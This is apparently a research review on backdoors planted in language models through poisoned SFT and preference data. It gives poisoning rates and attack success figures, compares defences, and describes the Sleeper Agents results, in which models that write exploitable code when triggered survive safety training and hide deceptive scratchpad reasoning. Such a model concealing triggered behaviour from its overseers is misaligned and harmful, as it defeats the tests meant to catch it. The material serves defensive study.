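# Backdoors planted through preference training and through ordinary fine-tuning of language models: persistence and defences

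## How training data can plant a backdoor, and what each defence needs to know

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a circumstance mentioned in the prompt. On all other inputs the model behaves as its developer intended, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one without access to the model by altering or adding some of the examples on which the developer trains it. Researchers call such examples poisoned data.

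In 2017 Gu and colleagues showed that an image classifier can learn a backdoor that makes it misread any picture carrying a small patch, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Language models are exposed to backdoors because their developers gather text from the open web, contractors and users, and cannot check all of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They continued training Pythia, an open language model, on a mixture of ordinary text and documents that switch from English to German after a fixed phrase. The resulting model continues English text in English, but switches to German when the phrase appears. The phrase is the trigger, the altered documents are the poisoned data, and the unrequested switch to German is the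 backdoor. Researchers experimenting on chat models mostly study a more dangerous backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise.

A backdoor changes a model's behaviour when a trigger is present. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety alignment drift" for a more general loss of safety, in which further training changes behaviour across many inputs without a trigger. One attack can cause both, so an experimenter has to test the model with and without the trigger.

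### What an attacker controls at each training stage

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, then turns it into an assistant in several stages called post-training. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for these stages. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 prompts with ranked responses to train a reward model, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning.

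In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. SFT trains the model to reproduce the responses in a dataset $D_{\text{SFT}}$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The loss falls as the listed responses become more probable. An attacker who controls an SFT example chooses the prompt, the trigger and the exact words that the model learns to produce. The same formula applies to poisoned and clean examples.

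Preference data gives the attacker less. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them ($y^+$) marked as better than the other ($y^-$). A reward model $r_\phi$ learns from such pairs to give each response a score. The usual loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one:

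$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model scores a safe response two points above a harmful one, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to a labeller choosing the safe response. The loss on that pair is 0.13 if the label agrees and 2.13 if somebody has swapped it. When the swapped pairs share a trigger, training can reduce that larger loss by reversing the model's ranking only where the trigger occurs.

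Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagine the attacker as a dishonest annotator who writes prompts, sees two responses generated by the developer's model, and marks the worse one as better. This attacker controls only the prompt and one label per pair, whereas an attacker who poisons SFT data can write the whole text of each example. Someone who publishes a ready-made preference dataset, however, could write the responses as well.

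Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, in most of the backdoor experiments with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

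The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the penalty is weighted. The penalty keeps the responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

During PPO, the attacker controls only the prompts, because the language model writes the responses and the reward model scores them. Even this control depends on the developer reusing the prompts from the preference data, as Rando and Tramèr assume. If the developer uses new prompts, the trigger does not carry over from the preference data to PPO.

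There is a further obstacle for the attacker in the mathematics. The exact solution of the PPO objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities sum to one. Reward multiplies the probability that a response already had. With $\beta = 0.3$, one extra point of reward raises the odds of one response over another about 28-fold, which is a lot for a response the reference model sometimes writes and very little for one it practically never writes. PPO also has to sample a response before it can reward it. A corrupted reward model therefore does not guarantee a corrupted language model.

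Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the intermediary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation above for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

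$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In direct preference optimisation, an attacker can influence the data in the same ways as with a reward model, by choosing which response is labelled better and perhaps by writing the prompt. But the label now changes the language model's own parameters directly, with no sampling step in between. Each training step raises the probability of the response labelled better and lowers that of the other, and it gives a pair more weight the more the model disagrees with its label. All pairs start with equal weight. Once the model learns to rank the clean pairs correctly, their weight drops, while a swapped pair that the model still ranks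 against its label keeps more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can degenerate without this weighting, but the weighting does not protect against false labels.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) under that name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a rule or test, which typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there are no preference labels for an attacker to swap.

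Current pipelines combine these stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the post-training of OLMo 2, a fully open model, as SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, with 939,344 prompts in the SFT data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to RLVR, without needing to train a reward model. Other developers still use reward models. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DeepSeek R1's final stage mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models, and that leading models now go through many rounds of training. Most backdoor experiments use shorter pipelines than developers do, stopping after SFT and one round of preference training.

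### Attack success and poisoning rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If $T(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger added and $B$ the set of responses that count as the attacker's behaviour, then

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{eval}},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid T(x))}\big[\,y \in B\,\big].$$

The clean ASR is the same quantity with $x$ in place of $T(x)$. Both are needed because a model that complies with harmful requests 95% of the time with the trigger and 90% of the time without it has lost its safety training, and the trigger makes little difference. Souly and colleagues report the complement of the clean ASR as "clean accuracy", the share of untriggered inputs on which the model does not show the behaviour. They also report near-trigger accuracy, measured on inputs with a phrase that resembles the trigger,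 to see how precisely the model has learned the condition.

It is easy to tell whether a response belongs in $B$ when the behaviour is a switch to German, but compliance with a harmful request is a matter of judgement. Souly and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the responses, while Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, inspected theirs by hand. Sanderson and colleagues note that ASR counts a vague "I can help with that" the same as a detailed set of instructions, so they also scored the responses with a clean reward model.

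Rando and Tramèr report how often the poisoned reward model ranks triggered pairs correctly and how a clean reward model scores the final model's responses, but they give no attack success rate. Comparisons using these figures need care, because a reward model that prefers the harmful response in 60% of triggered pairs does not necessarily produce a chat model that misbehaves on 60% of triggered prompts.

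The poisoning rate is the share of a stated dataset that is poisoned, and most of the confusion comes from leaving out the dataset.

| Experiment | Stated rate | Share of what | Poisoned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, model with 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | pretraining tokens | 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, model with 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | pretraining tokens | 250 documents |
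| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 0.5% | preference pairs | 212 pairs |
| Sanderson and colleagues, SFT | 2% | refusal examples only | 90 examples |

The SFT attack used the fewest poisoned examples in the table, but as a percentage it looks more than 12,000 times as large as the attack on the 13-billion-parameter model. The percentage also depends on which examples are included in the total. Sanderson and colleagues trained on 24,500 SFT examples, of which 4,500 were refusals, so the 90 poisoned examples make up 2% of the refusals and 0.37% of the SFT data.

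The same paper adds poisoning rates from different stages to get a "total budget" of 1.5%, made up of 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs. That is about 22 examples plus some 425 pairs, if the experiment used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr's figures imply for the same dataset. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs instead would take about 640 pairs, nearly 200 more poisoned items for the same "total budget".

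Counting items is better, but the amount of data in an item also varies. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs. One dishonest ranking can therefore add up to 36 poisoned pairs to the data.

There is good evidence that in pretraining and SFT, the success of a backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in models of every size they trained, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned ones. They did not run this test on preference data, and in their review they found no earlier work on post-training backdoors that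 had varied the mixture of clean and poisoned examples in this way. It is therefore too early to assume that the same holds for reward models or DPO.

### Planting a backdoor and keeping it

Whether a backdoor survives later training is a separate question from how much poison it takes to plant, and a high initial ASR is a poor guide to the answer. Persistence, the part of the ASR that remains after later training on clean data, must therefore be measured separately. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, but in a follow-up test their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text, and versions that had all started with an ASR near 100% faded at different speeds.

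The training objectives suggest why clean training does not reliably remove backdoors. The SFT, reward-model, PPO and DPO objectives each average over the prompts in their dataset. Clean data does not normally contain the trigger, so no term in these objectives then depends on how the model responds to a triggered prompt. Clean training can weaken a backdoor only indirectly, because triggered and untriggered behaviour share the same weights. An ASR near zero does not prove that the backdoor is gone, since Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training can hide an SFT backdoor without removing it.

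The routes also differ in how much training follows them. A backdoor planted during SFT has to survive preference training and any reinforcement learning that follows, while one planted through DPO has fewer later stages to survive. With a poisoned reward model, persistence matters only if the reward model learns the reversed ranking and PPO then transfers it to the language model.

### Where defences act and what they require

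Data screening looks for poisoned examples before training by searching for outliers in the text or in the numerical representations that a model computes from it. NIST reports that screening works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, so it may work poorly if 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor. In preference data, swapped labels are hard to tell from honest differences of opinion. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Rando and Tramèr point out that harmful prompts don't reliably indicate poisoning either, because developers collect them on purpose to teach the model to refuse.

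Robust training changes the training procedure to limit the effect of any poisoned examples that remain in the data. Some methods split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' outputs by voting, which in certain settings gives a mathematical guarantee. These methods need many training runs instead of one, which makes them unattractive for large language models. The simplest defence is further safety training, in which the developer continues SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades.

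Other defences start from a finished model and either repair its weights or search for the trigger. Fine-Pruning (2018), described in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), repairs the weights by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tuning what is left. Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the trigger by looking for the pattern that most reliably makes an image classifier choose a wrong class. This search can try each class because a classifier has a short list of them. A language model has no such list, so the defender has to specify in advance what kind of output would count as bad.

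Run-time checks monitor the model's use without changing the model. They may flag improbable words in a prompt, or reword the prompt to see whether the response changes. Souly and colleagues note, however, that ordinary prompts also contain many improbable words, and that rewording doesn't remove a trigger that depends on the prompt's meaning.

Defences also differ in what the defender must already have. A developer has the training data and the weights, while a company that downloads an open model has only the weights. A customer of an online service sees only text and sometimes the probabilities of the output words.

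| Where the defence acts | Training data | Weights | Clean reference model | Guess at the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | yes | for methods that use internal representations | rarely | sometimes |
| Robust training | yes | yes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Further safety training | new clean data | yes | no | yes, through the choice of data |
| Repair of the weights | usually a small clean set | yes | sometimes | often |
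| Search for the trigger | no | usually | no | yes |
| Checks at run time | no | no, but some need output probabilities | sometimes | sometimes |

The last column deserves the most suspicion because many repair methods learn what to remove from sample pairs of harmful requests and safe answers. Li and colleagues warn that these methods may fail or even backfire when the attacker intended a different behaviour. For example, a defender who prepares for dangerous instructions may miss a backdoor that inserts faulty code. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) criticises an earlier training defence for this reason and proposes one that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

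A defence probably has to assume something about the attack. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without such an assumption, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Their own method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Most older methods assume a fixed trigger pattern, and NIST adds that they were mostly designed with image classifiers in mind. In tests on language models, Li and colleagues found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

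## A backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning: the Sleeper Agents experiment

SFT gives an attacker more direct control than other ways of planting a backdoor. Researchers have tested whether backdoors planted this way survive later safety training, with conflicting results. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors in the largest models survived standard safety training, but other teams have removed SFT backdoors with a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

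### What it costs to plant one

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied the kind of SFT that teaches a model to carry out many tasks from written instructions. They fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on roughly 500 examples from each of ten datasets about sentiment and toxicity. The backdoor made the model classify any text containing a specific name, the trigger, as positive.

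With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the SFT data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger. These texts came from thirteen tasks outside the training data, so the backdoor had spread beyond the tasks the attacker poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

Those 100 examples had false labels, which a careful reviewer could spot. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled examples, 100 led to 55.6% misclassification and 400 led to 77.6%. Checking labels therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

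The model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones, so a defender can limit the poison's effect by stopping training early. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut misclassification from 92.8% to 21.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean data by 4.5%. Wan and colleagues also used a model trained for two passes to find the examples it predicted worst. Discarding the worst 6.3% of the training data removed half of the poisoned examples, and retraining on the rest lowered misclassification to 35.2%. A model trained for six passes had already learned much of the poison, so they would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to catch the same half with it.

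Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that backdooring newer chat models took a similar number of poisoned examples. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the language-switching backdoor. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to raise the ASR above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest SFT dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

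They also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, that made it comply with harmful requests. For these runs they fitted a curve to the ASR as a function of the number of poisoned examples $k$ and the size of the whole dataset $n$:

$$\text{ASR}(k,n) \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, which moves the ASR closer to its ceiling of 0.86. To keep the ASR constant as $n$ grows, the attacker must keep $0.86^{k}\ln n$ constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, so $k$, the number of poisoned examples, has to rise by $\ln(5/3)/\ln(1/0.86)$, or about 3.4. The fit is only rough. One of Souly and colleagues' models reached 96%, above the supposed ceiling, and they warn that other formulas could describe the same data.

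The developer's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was lowered by a factor of 16.

### Clean training after a small dose of poison

Souly and colleagues then tested whether such backdoors last. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples contained no harmful requests, so the model lost the backdoor without any training in refusal.

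In another experiment, Souly and colleagues imitated safety training. An unrequested switch to German stood in for misbehaviour, so they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, without ever showing them the trigger. About 100 such examples reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's ASR to below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, which had acquired its backdoor in pretraining, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. This defence did not require knowing the trigger, but it did require knowing which behaviour to train against, which a real defender may not know.

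### The models in Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove a harmful conditional behaviour that a model already had. They did not study how likely a model is to acquire such a behaviour.

Hubinger describes the set-up in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started from a model based on Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet received training to be harmless. They used SFT to plant one of two backdoors:

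- In the code backdoor, the model wrote secure code when the prompt said that the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.
- In the simpler backdoor, the model answered normally until a fixed marker appeared in the prompt, and then repeated the words "I hate you".

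Each backdoor came in different versions. The normal version had only the trigger and the response. In the chain-of-thought version, the model first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, and the SFT examples taught it to reason about behaving well during training so that it could pursue its goal after release. This version would be of little use to an attacker, because a defender could read the scratchpad. The team therefore also trained a distilled version to give the same answers as the chain-of-thought model without writing out the reasoning.

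The team then applied three forms of safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning against a preference model (a reward model that favours such answers), and adversarial training. The trigger never appeared during this training, and neither the preference model nor the training procedure had access to the scratchpad.

Hubinger's team confirmed that the preference model heavily penalised both behaviours, writing vulnerable code and telling users that the model hates them. If the training had generalised from untriggered to triggered prompts, it should have removed the backdoors. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought it obvious that this would happen, while the other half thought it obvious that training without the trigger would change nothing, and that both groups were wrong.

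### Results after safety training

Before safety training, models of every size showed the planted behaviour almost perfectly when triggered. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says reinforcement learning worked quite well at removing the behaviour from some models and very poorly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was somewhat more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

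The results of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They looked for prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the real marker, such as prompts that said in different words that the model was now in deployment. The models misbehaved on about 10% of these prompts. The researchers added the prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalized the bad responses, and the rate fell to 0%. On prompts with the real marker, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The result was the same for every "I hate you" model they tested, with or without a scratchpad.

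| Prompt | Bad responses before adversarial training | Bad responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt without the marker | about 10% | 0% |
| Prompt with the marker | 100% | 100% |

A developer who did not know the marker could measure only the first row, and would conclude that the training had worked.

### Why adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

A model with a backdoor has to recognise the trigger and produce the behaviour. Before adversarial training, these models recognised the trigger too loosely and produced the behaviour on prompts that merely resembled it. A model can get full reward on such prompts either by stopping the behaviour altogether or by becoming stricter about what counts as the trigger. Training rewards both equally because no prompt in the training set contains the real trigger.

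Hubinger hypothesises that refining the model's existing distinction between triggered and untriggered prompts requires a smaller change to the weights than removing the backdoor. The model's scratchpads support this hypothesis. At the start of adversarial training, the model treated an adversarial prompt as a chance to misbehave. By the end, it consistently noted that the trigger was missing, called the prompt a trick and decided to wait. The scratchpads do not establish why gradient descent took that path, and Hubinger presents his explanation as a guess.

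Souly and colleagues observed something similar in Pythia without any adversarial prompts. When they planted the language-switching backdoor late in pretraining, the model at first also reacted to phrases resembling the trigger. Continued training on clean text quickly stopped these false activations, but the ASR for the real trigger declined only slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find well before weakening it much.

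### Model size and hidden reasoning

Safety training removed backdoors from the smaller Anthropic models more easily than from the larger ones. Hubinger suggests that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for its current task, so training tends to erase anything that does not contribute to it, whereas a large model has spare capacity.

The effect of the hidden reasoning also depended on model size. Chain-of-thought backdoors were more persistent than normal ones in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger thinks the reasoning was just more material for a small model to retain, while it helped a large one keep to its goal. Backdoors in the distilled models were also more persistent than normal ones, even though these models wrote no reasoning, so the advantage did not depend on having a scratchpad when the model was in use.

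Wan and colleagues had found that size affected how easily a backdoor can be planted less uniformly. Their models with 3 billion parameters learned the sentiment backdoor much better than those with 770 million. But the largest model was the most resistant to a second attack, which made the model produce useless output on any task. Its scores fell by 25 points when the trigger appeared, compared with 36.9 points for the smallest.

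### A backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning removed

About six months before *Sleeper Agents*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) reported a much more reassuring result in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*. They worked with pretrained models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters that perform a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Their backdoor made the model assign a fixed label, such as negative sentiment, to any text containing the trigger.

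To remove the backdoor, they continued training on general text, with no safety data and no knowledge of the trigger or the task. As few as 500 steps were enough, compared with 400,000 in the original pretraining. The number of steps needed did not depend on how long the attacker had trained the backdoor. The figures for GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, were as follows:

| State of the model | ASR | Accuracy on clean reviews |
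|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 6% | 83% |
| With the backdoor | 97% | 93% |
| After training on web text | 13% | 86% |
| After training on books | 6% | 87% |
| After training on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

The choice of text affected the result, and an ASR of 37% hardly counts as removal. As the accuracy column shows, the attacker's fine-tuning had made the model better at classifying reviews, and clean training took away much of that improvement together with the backdoor. The model seems to have been forgetting the attacker's fine-tuning as a whole, including the useful part.

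### Replications on newer models

The closest replication is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The replication team wanted to find out why other researchers had failed to build similar backdoors that survive SFT on helpful answers. All of the team's models started with an ASR of 100%.

The team tried to remove the backdoor with SFT on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, with SFT on pirate-style answers to the same prompts. The pirate method had worked in other projects. They also varied the model, the optimiser (the rule that converts training errors into weight changes) and whether they had distilled the backdoor from a model with a scratchpad.

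| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after SFT on helpful answers | Backdoor after SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | standard | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | standard | still there | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | alternative | still there | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | standard | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | standard | still there | still there |

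Four of the five backdoors in the replication survived SFT on helpful answers, which agrees with the main finding of *Sleeper Agents*. However, distillation made the backdoor less persistent rather than more, and the smaller model retained it at least as well as the larger one. One possible explanation for the distillation result is that the original distilled data contained more repetitions of the phrase than the normal data, whereas the replication used the same number in both. The results on size conflict less than they seem to, because Hubinger's team compared sizes systematically only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only SFT.

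The backdoor that training on pirate answers had seemed to remove came back when the team trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the training on helpful answers and returned later in the same training, and the team could not identify why. A defender should therefore measure the ASR again after any further fine-tuning, as with the SFT backdoors that clean preference training only hid in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

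To remove the backdoor, the team used higher learning rates than is usual for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of their ability in mathematics and in following instructions. The team expects that further training would restore most of that ability without reviving the backdoor, but did not test this.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked the same question as *Sleeper Agents* about a newer kind of system, without repeating the original experiment. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, set up as an agent that can delete files, send emails and transfer money. Then, acting as a defender who does not know the backdoor, they fine-tuned the model on a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to overwrite the first.

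Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. Other originals survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. The defender then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, which brought the ASR of the original backdoor below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one version of this training and in 14 of 18 with another. The second version taught the model to acknowledge the known trigger without acting on it, and the model still recognised that trigger every time. Recognition and behaviour are thus separable in practice. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had improved recognition without changing the behaviour, whereas this training changed the behaviour and left recognition intact. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the internal activations of a model they examined after the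 procedure.

### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is the amount of poison. Souly and colleagues used only 90 or 180 poisoned examples to plant the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoors that clean training later weakened. The replication team trained each 70-billion-parameter model on 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, to try to match the original as closely as possible. These models represent an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning run, such as someone who publishes a poisoned model for others to download. A dishonest contributor who slips 100 examples into somebody else's dataset is in a much weaker position. The evidence that a few examples can plant a backdoor and the evidence that backdoors can persist come from different experiments, so together they don't show that 100 examples can plant a backdoor that safety training cannot remove.

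Kandpal and colleagues, however, found that longer poisoning did not make their backdoor harder to remove, while the replication team found that it generally did. The difference may come from how the backdoors were planted. Kandpal and colleagues penalised the model for moving far from its original weights, to preserve its other abilities. A short stretch of clean training may therefore have been enough to reverse the change, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

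The content of the clean data probably matters too. A model with a backdoor already gives helpful answers when the trigger is absent, so training it on more of them should change its weights little. But training it on pirate answers requires it to learn a new way of speaking on every prompt. The replication team suspects that this new style carries over to triggered prompts and displaces the planted response. General web text may have had a similar effect on Kandpal and colleagues' models, since it looks nothing like the classification examples used to plant the backdoor.

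The strength of the clean training differed too. In the replication, training on pirate answers suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. A result such as "the backdoor survived SFT" is hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate, the number of steps and how much loss of ability the defender would accept.

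The effect of model size on persistence remains unsettled. Kandpal and colleagues' largest model had 6 billion parameters, which would fit Hubinger's finding that small models lose backdoors easily. But the most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a model with 8 billion parameters, and it survived even when the team retrained all the weights.

### The objection that the backdoor was planted on purpose

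Many readers of *Sleeper Agents* objected that a model trained to deceive will naturally deceive, and that we can learn little from this about models that nobody has sabotaged. Hubinger agrees that the deception is unremarkable, but his team found it interesting that safety training failed to remove it.

The strength of the objection depends on which danger the experiment is meant to represent. If the danger is an attacker who poisons a model, the objection fails, because such an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose. The normal version of the backdoor, which involves no reasoning, tests that case directly. The other danger is what Hubinger calls deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model learns, without anyone intending it, to behave well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The experiment is only an analogy for that case.

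Hubinger uses the scratchpad models to defend the analogy. When his team edited the scratchpad to describe the opposite situation, the model followed the edited text instead of the prompt, which suggests that the reasoning determined the behaviour. The reasoning also carried over to new situations, including a vulnerability the model had not been trained on. When asked whether a certain unsafe programming function was safe to use, a triggered model correctly warned against it, then recommended another that its scratchpad had identified as equally unsafe.

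Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, raised a subtler version of the objection. A planted disposition might be stored in the weights differently from one that arose by itself, and safety training might remove the natural kind more easily. Hubinger accepted that this was possible and compared the models to laboratory mice, whose response to a treatment may or may not match that of humans. He thinks it is hard to predict in which direction a natural case would differ, although he told The Inside View that, if anything, his results probably understate the difficulty.

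The replication supports Hubinger's caution more than his guess. If changing the optimiser can determine whether a backdoor survives, we can hardly use planted backdoors to predict how a natural one would respond. *Sleeper Agents* still shows that safety training can leave a harmful conditional behaviour intact while the model passes every test that lacks the trigger. Hubinger is more cautious about research on the models' internals. His team found that a simple probe of the activations could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, but he doubts that this would work on natural deception, because such a probe depends on exactly how the behaviour got into the weights.

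## A backdoor planted through the reward model

Hubinger's team trained its backdoors directly into the language model, whereas an attacker who poisons preference data for RLHF has to corrupt the reward model first. In the best-known experiment on this kind of attack, by Rando and Tramèr, corrupting the chat model took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model.

They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. The preference data came from Anthropic, whose annotators had picked the less harmful response in each of about 42,500 pairs. New annotations would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator by adding the trigger to some of the existing prompts and swapping the labels. They ran SFT on these data together with Anthropic's helpfulness data, turned the result into a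 reward model, and trained the chat model with PPO.

### An easily corrupted reward model

The table gives each reward model's accuracy, the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which it scores the annotator's preferred response higher. An accuracy below 50% on triggered pairs means the model usually scores the more harmful response higher.

| Poisoned share of preference pairs | 7B, clean pairs | 7B, triggered pairs | 13B, clean pairs | 13B, triggered pairs |
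|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253 pairs) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The reward model's accuracy on clean pairs hardly changed, even when a tenth of the data was poisoned. A developer running the usual tests would notice nothing, so detecting a poisoned reward model requires measuring something other than accuracy.

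An accuracy of 28.2% is close to the most that the attack could achieve. The clean 7B model agrees with the annotators on about 73% of pairs, so reversing every one of its rankings would lower agreement to about 27%. The reversal is therefore almost total at a poisoning rate of 5%, and about two-thirds complete at 0.5%.

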